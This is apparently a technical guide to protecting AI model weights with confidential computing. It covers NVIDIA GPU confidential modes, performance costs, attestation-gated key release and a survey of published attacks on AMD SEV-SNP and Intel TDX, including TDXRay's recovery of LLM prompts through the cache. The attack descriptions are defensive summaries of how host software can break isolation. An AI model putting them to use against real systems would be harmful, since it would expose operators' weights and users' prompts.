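Alice's server can now copy its weights to the GPU. The driver software encrypts each piece with AES-GCM, which also produces a tag for detecting changes, and puts the ciphertext in a shared area of main memory called a bounce buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the protected region. An administrator who reads the buffer, or someone who taps the PCIe link, gets only ciphertext. Resending an old message also fails, because both sides count the messages and the count is part of the encryption.

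Data leaving the protected region goes through the same steps in reverse. The GPU also prevents a computing unit that has accessed the protected region from accessing memory outside it, so a program running on that unit can't simply write the weights to unprotected memory.

When Alice gives the GPU back, it deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again. With ordinary passthrough, she had to rely on the provider to wipe the memory.

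### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB address range that the host uses to access an H100's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, this fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these fields contain, and the researchers ask it to do so.

They also found weaknesses in the channel that carries commands. The driver encrypts the commands but not the pointers to the next command, so a malicious host could repeat, reorder or drop commands. The time a large transfer takes on this channel can also reveal its size. None of these weaknesses exposed any weights.

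The researchers couldn't fully check the path that the weights take, because NVIDIA's CUDA software, which programs use to access the GPU, is closed-source. They did see CUDA fetch the session keys for the copy engines and call OpenSSL, a standard encryption library. In a different test, Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the confidential VM and recorded 8.44 GiB passing through OpenSSL's decryption. This suggests that all the bulk data was encrypted, although the weights travel in the other direction, from the VM to the GPU.

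A server also has maintenance routes that bypass its operating system. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode the GPU disables its hardware debugging port and gives the motherboard's management controller only basic health information. It also turns off the GPU's performance counters. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential-computing software (2025) state that attestation identifies a GPU in this mode and fails.

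### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Alice's model needs eight GPUs, so the security of its weights also depends on the links between them. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, one confidential VM gets all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches that connect them. Traffic between the GPUs and the CPU is encrypted, but Hopper doesn't encrypt the data that GPUs send each other over NVLink. This data is mostly intermediate results, although some serving systems also copy weights between GPUs. The host doesn't control the switches in this mode, so an attacker would probably need physical access to read the NVLink traffic.

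Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink, but the software arrived later than the hardware. The August 2025 white paper describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the software supported only one B200. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running eight. Anyone assessing an existing setup therefore has to check the driver and firmware versions as well as the GPU model.

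| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential VM | One, or all eight on certain servers | Up to eight |
| Transfers to and from the processor | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | The same; the hardware also has a direct encrypted link |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Host access to protected GPU memory | Blocked | Blocked |

The direct link would let the GPU read the confidential VM's private memory without a bounce buffer. The GPU and the processor identify each other using a protocol called TDISP, and the hardware then encrypts the PCIe traffic. Intel calls its part of this TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues found that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers on both generations. Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026, but in June 2026 the method was not yet available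 on Asad and Grunseid's server.

Rubin is NVIDIA's third GPU generation with confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack and runs almost as fast as it would without encryption. This is a marketing claim, and none of the benchmarks below covers Rubin.

### Do Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory?

Sources disagree on whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts the weights in its memory or only controls access to them. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights remain encrypted there. Gu and colleagues describe data in GPU memory as plaintext protected by a firewall, but they tested only the H100.

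NVIDIA's documents mostly support the view that GPU memory holds plaintext behind a firewall. The exception is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which the release notes say encrypts its traffic with external memory chips. Their entries for Hopper and the B200 describe encrypted transfers to the confidential VM but don't mention encrypted GPU memory. The white paper describes encryption where data enters and leaves the GPU. One sentence about keeping keys from the hypervisor mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but it doesn't specify which GPUs.

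The placement of the memory may explain the difference. On the RTX PRO 6000, the memory chips are next to the GPU on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. The B200's memory is in the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues think that trying to probe it would very likely damage the chip.

Most likely, the H100 and B200 only control access to the weights in their memory, while the RTX PRO 6000 also encrypts them. For the B200, this is an inference from what NVIDIA leaves out, so a buyer who needs certainty would need to ask NVIDIA. Asad and Grunseid's statement is weak evidence against it, because they measured speed and assumed the security. The difference matters mainly if someone can open the server, since the firewall blocks an administrator on the host in either case.

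### TPUs, Trainium and AMD accelerators

A confidential VM doesn't protect weights in the memory of an accelerator that lacks a confidential mode. Gu and colleagues mention research on such modes for other AI chips, but an operator has to check what a particular product and cloud service provide.

AMD's SEV-SNP protects memory attached to an AMD processor, but not the memory of an AMD Instinct accelerator in the same server. SEV-TIO can admit a device to the protected area, but it implements only the processor's side of the connection, so the accelerator must support the other side.

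AWS offers its Trainium chips through EC2, so they run on Nitro hosts. Nitro's restrictions on operators therefore apply, but customers still have to trust AWS itself. Similarly, Google designs its TPUs and runs the hosts in its own cloud, so customers there depend on Google for any assurance about who can read a TPU's memory.

Before putting valuable weights on any of these, Alice should ask the supplier whether the accelerator blocks the host from its memory and encrypts its link to the processor, and whether she can verify both through attestation. Without these protections, the administrator may be able to read the weights on the accelerator even if the confidential VM works correctly.

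### What NVIDIA does and doesn't promise

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what a confidential deployment on virtual machines protects against:

- a host administrator who tries to read the guest's memory
- an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on the disk
- someone who tries to extract keys from the places where virtual machines normally store secrets
- ordinary debugging and administration tools

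It also lists what the deployment does not protect against:

- a malicious virtual machine image from the model's provider
- flaws in the model server
- an application that logs its users' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels
- physical attacks
- an operator who switches the machine off or cuts its network connection

NVIDIA gives nearly the same list for containers managed with Kubernetes, where the protection also covers cluster administrators.

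The white paper claims to cover more physical attacks than the deployment guidance does. It includes protection against "basic physical attacks", such as probes on PCIe or main memory, and excludes only sophisticated ones. The deployment guidance excludes physical attacks without distinguishing between basic and sophisticated ones. Encryption does defeat a simple probe, so the white paper isn't wrong, but Alice should base her plans on the deployment guidance.

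### Measured costs

In published benchmarks, confidential computing reduced throughput, the number of tokens a server processes per second, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested Intel processors without a GPU and then an H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a machine with one H100 from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid used B200s, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, covers the newer B300. The table shows the percentage of normal throughput lost.

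| Benchmark | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor with TDX, no GPU | Llama2-7B | 5.5–10.7% | Under 20% longer |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama2-7B | 4–8% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | First token 21.8% later |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | First token 27.8% later |
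| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | First token up to 58% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | Mostly around 1%, at worst 6.5% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 3% | – |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% | Time per token changed by 0.9–8.1% |

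NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance. Its 14 throughput measurements average about 96%, and the lowest is 92.5%.

Confidential mode also reserves 700 MB of memory on a B200, under 0.5% of the total. Operators lose most tools for diagnosing slow GPU programs, because those tools could leak protected data. According to NVIDIA's release notes, MPS, a feature that lets several programs share a GPU efficiently, does not work in this mode. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use. Training, which also keeps the weights in GPU memory, was typically 10–13% slower on eight B200s.

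### Why the results differ

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a post by a confidential-computing vendor, reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 runs at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication, the amount of which depends on the software, the number of GPUs and the requests.

Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, it has to send a command. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds for this in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In their test with vLLM and a 9-billion-parameter model, the server sent about 185 commands for each step, in which it generates one token for every active request:

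$$185 \times (15.7 - 3.45)\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

With eight requests at a time, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which cut the server's throughput by a third. The percentage loss is smaller when the server handles more requests together, because each step takes longer but the extra time per step stays the same. An operator can reduce the number of commands by recording many GPU operations and submitting them together as a CUDA graph. In an artificial test, combining a whole step this way reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

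The loss of 34–39% on one B200 has another cause. A model server normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the server's scheduler had to wait for this copy, which left the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss. NVIDIA describes the same change for SGLang, the model server used in both its tests and Asad and Grunseid's. Alice should check whether the version she installs includes this change, because it can cut the loss on the same hardware from over a third to under 1%.

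NVLink encryption slows communication between GPUs, and software can't remove this overhead. It reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10–18%, depending on the kind of transfer. GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so requests with short answers slow down most. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight B200s, the performance loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight cut the 3% loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. This only helps with models that fit on four GPUs, and Alice's doesn't.

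Wang and colleagues used a single GPU, so NVLink can't explain their 15–17.5% overhead. They didn't record where the time went. The most likely explanation is that their software lacked the changes Asad and Grunseid made, but older hardware or slower encryption on the processor may also have contributed. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer in its operations guide because those versions encrypt faster on processors with certain instructions.

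The baselines differ as well. Chrapek and colleagues compared TDX with software running directly on the machine. An ordinary virtual machine lost 1.8–5.4% against that baseline, so someone who already uses virtual machines would lose only the remaining 3–7%. On a server with two processors, the loss rose to 12–24%, partly because the hardware also encrypts the connection between them.

NVIDIA and Phala have a commercial interest in reporting low figures, and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, presumably does too. But Asad and Grunseid also published the highest figure in the table and explained how to avoid it, which makes their low figures more credible.

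### How many extra servers

Suppose Alice also offers Mistral-7B and needs 100 servers with one H100 each when confidential mode is off. In Wang and colleagues' test, total throughput was 1,458.65 tokens per second with the mode off and 1,239.26 with it on. To handle the same load she needs:

$$100 \times \frac{1458.65}{1239.26} \approx 117.7$$

Alice has to run 118 servers, 18 more than before. Wang and colleagues describe the difference in throughput as a 17.7% drop, but they divide the difference by the confidential throughput. Relative to normal throughput, the drop is 15.0%. If Alice assumed she would lose 17.7% of normal throughput, she would calculate $100 / (1 - 0.177) \approx 121.5$ and pay for four servers too many.

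Work that takes 100 servers with no performance loss would need 104 at a 3% loss, as on the eight B200s, and 164 at 38.9%, the highest loss for unmodified software. Updating the model-serving software could therefore save far more than negotiating the price of the hardware.

Average throughput can also hide a bottleneck. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the confidential server reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the normal one kept improving up to about 40. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the normal one. Wang and colleagues call this point an anomaly because only the confidential server was already overloaded, but users would still notice the delay. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines and then testing with real traffic.

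### Loading time

Loading the weights suffers more than serving requests, because every byte has to pass through the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second to one B200 in one test. Elsewhere they give 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode, and they don't explain the difference between the two confidential figures. Each of Alice's GPUs needs 125 GB:

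$$\frac{125}{51.6} \approx 2.4\ \text{s}, \qquad \frac{125}{10} = 12.5\ \text{s}, \qquad \frac{125}{3.5} \approx 36\ \text{s}$$

These times assume that all eight GPUs load in parallel at full speed. Using more processor threads per GPU doesn't help, because only about one core's worth of encryption runs at a time for each.

Reading the weights from the disk in the earlier example takes 200 seconds in either mode. Copying them to the GPUs afterwards would take 10 to 33 seconds longer in confidential mode than in normal mode, but the added delay would be shorter if the server copies while it reads. The relative slowdown is much greater for a service that keeps weights in main memory to start models quickly, because the copy takes 12.5 or 36 seconds instead of 2.4. A service that often swaps models on the same GPU would face this delay at every swap.

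Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write directly to GPU memory. Without it, weights copied from a running server to a new one have to pass through the CPUs on both servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time this adds or how long a confidential VM takes to start, so an operator who needs to add servers quickly should test both.

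## Releasing the weight key only to verified software

Confidential mode stops the host's administrator from reading Alice's memory, but the administrator still decides which program starts in the protected virtual machine. As ANSSI describes it, the untrusted host copies an image into memory and hands it to the TEE. The host could instead hand the TEE a program that decrypts the weights and sends them to the administrator. The processor would encrypt that program's memory too, but this wouldn't stop the program from using its network connection.

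To steal the weights this way, the program needs the key that decrypts them. Alice can't put this key in her image, because the host receives the image unencrypted and could read the key. She has to send it after the virtual machine has started, and only once she knows what is running there. Attestation gives her a report of what is running, which she can trust because the hardware signs it with a key that the host can't obtain. Key release means sending the weight key only after checking such a report.

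A software sandbox can't give a remote owner comparable proof, because the host's software would have to report what is running, and the administrator can change that software. A security chip on the motherboard can sign hashes of what the host booted, but that doesn't stop the administrator from accessing the server's memory.

### From the encrypted file to the running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for key release. It relies on a key service, a system that stores keys and applies rules about who may use them. For Alice's model, with the GPU checks added, the procedure goes like this:

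1. Alice encrypts the weights with a data key. She then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that stays in the key service. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key can go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. She builds an image that contains an operating system, the GPU driver and a loader. A tool computes the image's measurement, a hash that serves as its fingerprint, and Alice puts this value on a list of approved images.
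3. The provider's host starts the image in a confidential VM. The hardware measures the first software to run, before it runs.
4. The loader creates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
5. The key service sends the loader a fresh random number. The loader asks the processor for a signed attestation report that includes a hash of this number and the temporary public key. It also collects a signed report from each GPU.
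6. The key service checks all the reports against its release policy.
7. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
8. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPUs through the encrypted channel.

The host carries all these messages, so the fifth step has to tie them together. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, describe the usual method. If $n$ is the random number and $k$ the temporary public key, the processor signs a report that contains

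$$d = H(n \,\|\, k)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means that one value follows the other. An administrator who replays last month's report fails because $n$ is new each time. Replacing $k$ with the administrator's own public key fails too, because the hash no longer matches.

The GPUs need their own reports because the processor can't attest to them. Even a report from a genuine GPU doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to Alice's virtual machine, since the host could relay the report from another server. The software inside the virtual machine must therefore check that the report comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted channel. The key service can rely on this check because the software is part of the measured image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which the key goes straight to the accelerator and the processor only forwards ciphertext.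 Only the accelerator would then need a TEE, but NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't work that way.

The size of the weights complicates the first step. Ciphers have limits on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to reach them. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB in a single message, so Alice's one-terabyte file needs at least 15 pieces:

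$$\frac{10^{12}}{6.87 \times 10^{10}} \approx 14.6$$

### How much of the software the report covers

Hashing an entire virtual machine before it starts would take too long. The hardware usually measures only the boot firmware, and each stage then measures the next one before starting it. The results go into special registers. If a register holds $r_{i-1}$ and the next component is $c_i$, the new value is

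$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

Software can extend a register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. A malicious kernel therefore can't erase the entry that the firmware made before starting it.

If one stage skips its measurement, an attacker can replace everything after it. ANSSI adds that the host can give the virtual machine more memory pages after start-up, and the report doesn't reflect their content. The first piece of code therefore has to check whatever it loads. Scopelliti and colleagues distinguish five levels of attestation:

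| Level | What the verifier has checked | What an administrator could still replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything, including the TEE itself |
| 1 | A genuine, up-to-date TEE | All software in the virtual machine |
| 2 | Also the boot firmware | The kernel and everything after it |
| 3 | Also the kernel, its start-up options and its initial file system | The main file system, including the model server |
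| 4 | Also the main file system | Nothing that loads at start-up |

Level 3 leaves Alice's weights exposed if the loader is on a disk that nobody has checked. The administrator can change the loader so that it sends the weights elsewhere, and the report to the key service will still show an approved kernel. Alice needs level 4, or an image small enough to fit in the initial file system that level 3 covers.

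Even an unmodified image can have several valid measurements. VPSBG, a small hosting company that measures its customers' own boot images, points out that two virtual machines that differ only in their number of processor cores produce different measurements. Alice therefore needs an entry for each machine size she rents.

### A sample release policy

Alice's policy could be quite short. The key service releases the data key only if all of these lines hold:

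1. The manufacturers' certificates confirm the signature on every report, and no manufacturer has revoked any of those certificates.
2. The processor's report contains the hash of this request's random number and public key.
3. The measurements of the firmware, kernel and file system match an image on Alice's approved list.
4. Debug mode is off in the virtual machine, and all eight GPUs are in confidential mode with their developer tools off.
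5. The security versions of the processor's firmware, the boot firmware and the GPU firmware are no lower than Alice's minimum.

In every other case, the service refuses and alerts Alice.

An altered image fails on line 3, because changing a single byte of the loader produces a completely different hash.

Line 4 rejects an image started in debug mode, which lets the host inspect it. Checking the measurement isn't enough, because the debug setting is in a separate field of the report. An administrator could start Alice's exact image in debug mode and its measurement would still be correct. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* also separates the two, listing the expected launch settings alongside the firmware's measurements.

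Line 5 catches outdated firmware, which would pass the first four lines if Alice's image were unchanged. The processor's manufacturer doesn't publish all of this firmware's source code, so Alice can't rebuild it, but she can require a minimum version. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the processor ties these version numbers to the key that signs the report, so a host can't claim a newer version than it runs.

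Line 1 is reliable only while the manufacturers' signing keys stay secret. It is also easy to implement badly. For example, in Google's developer walk-through *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the command checks for revoked certificates only if the user turns that option on.

Alice may also want to check where the machine is. An ordinary attestation report doesn't identify the operator, but cloud providers have started to add this information. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that AMD processors can sign the report with a key that identifies the cloud provider, instead of a key for the individual chip. Google publishes a register of its Intel hosts, where customers can look up a processor's identifier to find the host's location. Google also writes a hash of the customer's project, zone and machine number into the report. A stolen server somewhere else would have trouble passing these checks.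 These checks don't protect against Google itself, because it supplies both the register and the hash.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. For each, the table shows who could bypass the policy and what could prevent a legitimate server from starting.

| Place | Who could get the key without valid attestation | What could block a legitimate start |
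|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider; anyone who can edit the policy in Alice's cloud account | An outage at the provider |
| A service on Alice's own machine | Alice's administrators; anyone who breaks into the service | An outage at either site or on the link between them |
| A service inside the TEE | Nobody by editing a setting, if the policy is part of the measured code; otherwise someone who exploits a flaw in the TEE or the service | Loss of the key if every copy of the service stops |

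The provider's own service is the most convenient, because it may already support attestation. But someone who takes over an administrator's account at Alice's company can steal the weights without touching the confidential VM, so its attestation doesn't stop them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this case for AWS. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, and edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. Alice should therefore treat the right to edit the policy as the right to read the weights, and require at least two people to approve any change to it.

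Two-person approval doesn't restrain the provider, which runs the service. ANSSI notes that bringing one's own key doesn't help either, since protection still depends on the provider using that key as the customer intended. If Alice pays for a TEE because she doesn't trust the provider, storing the key with the provider defeats much of the purpose. A hardware security module, a device that stores keys and performs encryption itself, could in theory check attestation before using a key. In October 2025, ANSSI knew of none that did this for confidential VMs. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes a chip in Azure servers that holds keys and runs open-source firmware. The chip would help only if it also checked the virtual machine's attestation report.

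If Alice runs her own key service, the provider no longer controls the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems overstated, because Alice's own administrators could presumably still edit it. She also has to build a service that protects its keys and checks attestation correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both may be challenging. If the service accepts a signature without checking it properly, an attacker can substitute a malicious image.

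Alice could lose this benefit by letting the provider do the checking. In Google's *vTPM Remote Attestation on Confidential Virtual Machine*, another walk-through, the virtual machine sends its evidence to Google's attestation service and receives a token containing the result. If Alice's key service accepts such tokens, Google could get the key by issuing a false one. She can avoid this by checking the manufacturers' signatures herself. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, gives customers terms for describing how much they rely on such a service.

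A key service inside the TEE generates the key and never lets it out. RAND's top two security levels effectively require this arrangement. If the release rules are part of the measured code, an administrator can't edit them without changing the measurement. However, some confidential environments have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the memory of a machine that has to stay on. A second server can get the key only after the first has verified it. Updates are also awkward, because either the old version has to approve the new one or Alice has to encrypt the weights again from another copy. If that copy is in plaintext on an ordinary server, a thief can steal the weights from there without the key.

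The second option is probably the best compromise for most owners who want to exclude the provider. They can also keep the key service offline except when a server has to load weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models. If Alice restarts her server once a week and the key service is online for ten minutes each time, it is reachable for about 0.1% of the week. Keeping the key service offline doesn't suit a deployment that adds servers automatically when demand rises.

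### Boot code that customers can't inspect

Alice's policy depends on her knowing what a good measurement looks like. In a rented confidential VM, she may know this only for the parts she built, but not for the boot firmware, which the provider usually supplies. A provider's signature on this firmware proves who made it, but not what it does.

In October 2025 ANSSI concluded that customers could not verify every step of the boot process on the confidential VM offerings then available in the cloud. The gaps included firmware that customers couldn't inspect. Customers also couldn't always sign the kernel with their own certificate, and checks usually stopped once the kernel had started. Many measurements were stored in a virtual TPM, which imitates a security chip in software, and customers couldn't review its code. Some providers ran the virtual TPM outside the confidential VM, next to the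 hypervisor. An administrator who controls a virtual TPM can report Alice's approved kernel while a different one is running.

ANSSI's conclusion still seems broadly right, though the three largest clouds differ:

- **AWS** has gone furthest with the boot firmware. According to AWS's *UEFI*, customers who use AMD SEV-SNP can rebuild this firmware from source and match it with what their machine runs. But Edgeless Systems' *Feature status of clouds* lists AWS as having no confidential measured boot, so Alice would have to verify the later stages in another way. (Edgeless Systems makes software for confidential cloud clusters.)
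- **Microsoft** changed part of its service in February 2026. simranparkhe (2026), in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*, reports that Azure's new Intel machines are its first confidential VMs with OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor. A paravisor is a firmware layer inside the virtual machine that works like a small hypervisor beneath the customer's kernel, so its code matters a great deal. The announcement covers machines with at most 512 GiB of memory and mentions no GPUs. *Platform Baselines*, an anonymous guide, still rates the firmware of Azure's AMD machines as fully opaque.
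- **Google** publishes its firmware as a signed binary with the expected measurements. In the forum thread *Open source OVMF binaries*, the accepted answer to whether Google publishes the source for reproduction was "Not currently". That answer dates from May 2025 or earlier. The processor's report covers only the hardware and firmware, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, and evidence about the kernel comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages.

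Google's case matters for AI because one of the earlier benchmarks used a confidential H100 machine from Google Cloud. Intel TDX has registers for measuring later boot stages, and the processor signs their values without a virtual TPM. But the provider's firmware makes the first entries in those registers, so closed firmware remains a gap in verification.

Firmware can also change without notice. Google's confidential VMs pick up new firmware when they restart. *Transparency has value*, a blog post by deeglaze, notes that this lets the provider fix a serious flaw faster than most customers could. But if the owner accepts only a fixed list of exact measurements, a legitimate server will fail the check after an update. The owner could instead accept any firmware the provider has signed, but the provider could sign malicious firmware. A public log would make that harder to hide, and Microsoft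 keeps one for measurements of its own services.

An owner who needs to inspect everything can rent a whole physical server and install the virtual machine's firmware on it. ANSSI writes that technical solutions for this already exist, though designing them securely takes expertise.

### Images that nobody else can rebuild

A measurement identifies a binary, but people review source code. To check that the binary came from the reviewed source, someone has to compile the source again and get the same measurement, which requires a reproducible build. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried this with 115 TEE deployments. For 88 of them, the developers hadn't published both the source and a reference to compare with. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 from public documentation and three more with the developers' help. The other 105 deployments,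 91% of the total, were not reproducible.

Most of the mismatches they could explain had mundane causes. Microsoft's CCF framework gave a different measurement until its developers revealed the name of the folder they had built it in. Two projects created a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that advertises private contracts, had published its source, but its Intel SGX version included a signature made with an undisclosed key, so users couldn't confirm that the servers were running the published code.

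Most of the sample used SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single processes, and only three deployments used TDX, so the 91% figure can't be applied directly to confidential VMs with GPUs. The results on build tools are more useful to Alice. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for repeatable builds, such as Nix or Bazel, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that had no clear build system. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the tools' purpose.

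Alice needs this even if she builds the image herself and knows which source she used. If an intruder has altered her compiler, the malicious image will have a valid measurement and she will approve it. Building the same source on a second, independent machine would reveal the difference, unless the intruder has altered both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend including as little third-party software as possible, since every library in the image can read the weights or help an attacker to do so.

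Reproducible builds are hard to maintain, because an updated compiler or library can introduce new differences between builds. deeglaze doubts that many projects will keep their builds reproducible for long, and favours running the build in a TEE, which signs a statement linking the source to the result. Alice would then rely on the build environment's attestation, which has much the same weaknesses as her model server's attestation.

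### Old images that still pass

Suppose Alice discovers a flaw in her loader, releases a corrected image and adds its measurement to the list. If she forgets to delete the old entry, a malicious administrator can start the old image on a genuine, fully updated processor. This setup meets every condition in the policy, so the key service releases the key. The administrator can then use the known flaw to take over the loader, without breaking the hardware or forging anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Giving each entry an expiry date would limit the damage if she forgets to delete one.

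Outdated firmware is harder to deal with, because Alice doesn't control the provider's update schedule. If she raises the minimum version as soon as AMD or Intel publishes a fix, her servers may fail to restart until the provider has installed it. If she waits, hosts with the known flaw can still get the key. Newer firmware isn't always safer either. deeglaze gives the example of a release that introduces a new bug, which a minimum version would let through.

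Removing an image from the list also does not affect servers that have already received the key. Alice has to shut them down separately. If she suspects that someone has copied the data key, she can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but a thief who also saved the old encrypted file can still decrypt it.

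## Judging hardware isolation by the attacks that have broken it

Alice's key service hands over the weight key because a processor has signed a report. This is safe only if the processor keeps the host out of her virtual machine's memory and nobody can make it sign a false report or copy its signing key. Researchers have repeatedly broken these conditions on both AMD and Intel hardware.

The most useful way to sort the attacks is by what the attacker needs beforehand. Some require only control of the host's software, which every administrator has and a tenant gains by escaping from a sandbox. Others also require someone to open the server and tamper with its memory modules, which locks and guards can prevent.

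### Attacks through the host's software

According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a confidential VM still relies on the host's hypervisor to schedule it, handle its input and output, and manage the machine. Many software attacks abuse one of these jobs.

One job is delivering interrupts, which make the processor stop its current work and run a handler, a kernel routine that deals with an event such as an arriving packet. In Heckler and WeSee, two attacks from 2024, a malicious hypervisor sends interrupts that the guest's kernel doesn't expect, and the guest's handlers then change what its programs do. Both affect AMD SEV-SNP, and Heckler also affects Intel TDX. Neither breaks the encryption, so the remedy is mostly to harden the guest. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recommends using AMD's privilege levels inside the virtual machine, which can separate the guest's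 kernel from the code that receives interrupts.

Other attacks exploit faults in the processor. CacheWarp (2023) used a faulty instruction on AMD processors to undo a guest's recent writes to memory. For example, if a login program had just replaced a "yes" with a "no", the old "yes" could come back. StackWarp, published in January 2026, lets the host divert a program in the guest by moving its stack pointer, which marks where the program keeps its temporary data and the addresses it will return to. AMD has fixed both flaws with updates that raise the security version in the attestation report, so Alice can refuse hosts that haven't installed them.

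When a machine starts, AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor on the chip, sets up the reverse map table, which records the ownership of memory pages. RMPocalypse (2025) attacked this setup by exploiting poor coordination between the secure processor and the main cores, and Fabricked (2026) attacked it by altering the routes that data takes inside the chip. AMD released firmware updates against both.

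*Mior* (2026) describes another way to misuse those routes. The attacker redirects the secure processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device the attacker controls. The secure processor's check of its work still passes, although the real table is uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. According to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, the attacker must control the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) as well as the hypervisor. A provider's administrator may well control both, but a tenant who has escaped into the hypervisor may not control the BIOS.

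The host can also learn secrets by single-stepping a guest, which means interrupting it after each instruction and observing the effects. Intel built a countermeasure into TDX, but TDXdown (2024) still extracted information from TDX. ANSSI notes that researchers have used such countermeasures themselves to leak data. TDXploit added new techniques in 2025.

TDXRay (2026) reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word from an encrypted TDX virtual machine, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The program that splits text into tokens looks up each token in a table, and the host could see which 64-byte blocks of memory those lookups touched. This method probably threatens Alice's users much more than her model, because the table locations depend on the words being looked up, whereas a matrix multiplication normally reads the weights in an order that doesn't depend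 on their values.

*SKYFALL*, which became public in November 2026 in the same week as Mior, recovers data a guest has left in an AMD processor's cache. Any key Alice's loader uses may pass through that cache.

None of these attacks needs special equipment. The table also includes an attack on AMD's signing keys.

| Attack | Platform | What the attacker gains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | SEV-SNP | Undoes a guest's writes | AMD update |
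| Heckler, WeSee (2024) | SEV-SNP; Heckler also TDX | Changes what a guest's programs do | Hardening of the guest |
| TDXdown (2024) | TDX | Observes a guest step by step | Further techniques in 2025 despite countermeasures |
| RMPocalypse (2025), Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Disables protection of guest memory | AMD updates |
| StackWarp (2026) | SEV-SNP | Diverts a guest's programs or corrupts their data | AMD update |
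| TDXRay (2026) | TDX | Users' prompts | Vendors don't claim to prevent leaks through the cache |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | The secret behind the chip's signing keys | AMD sees no need for action |
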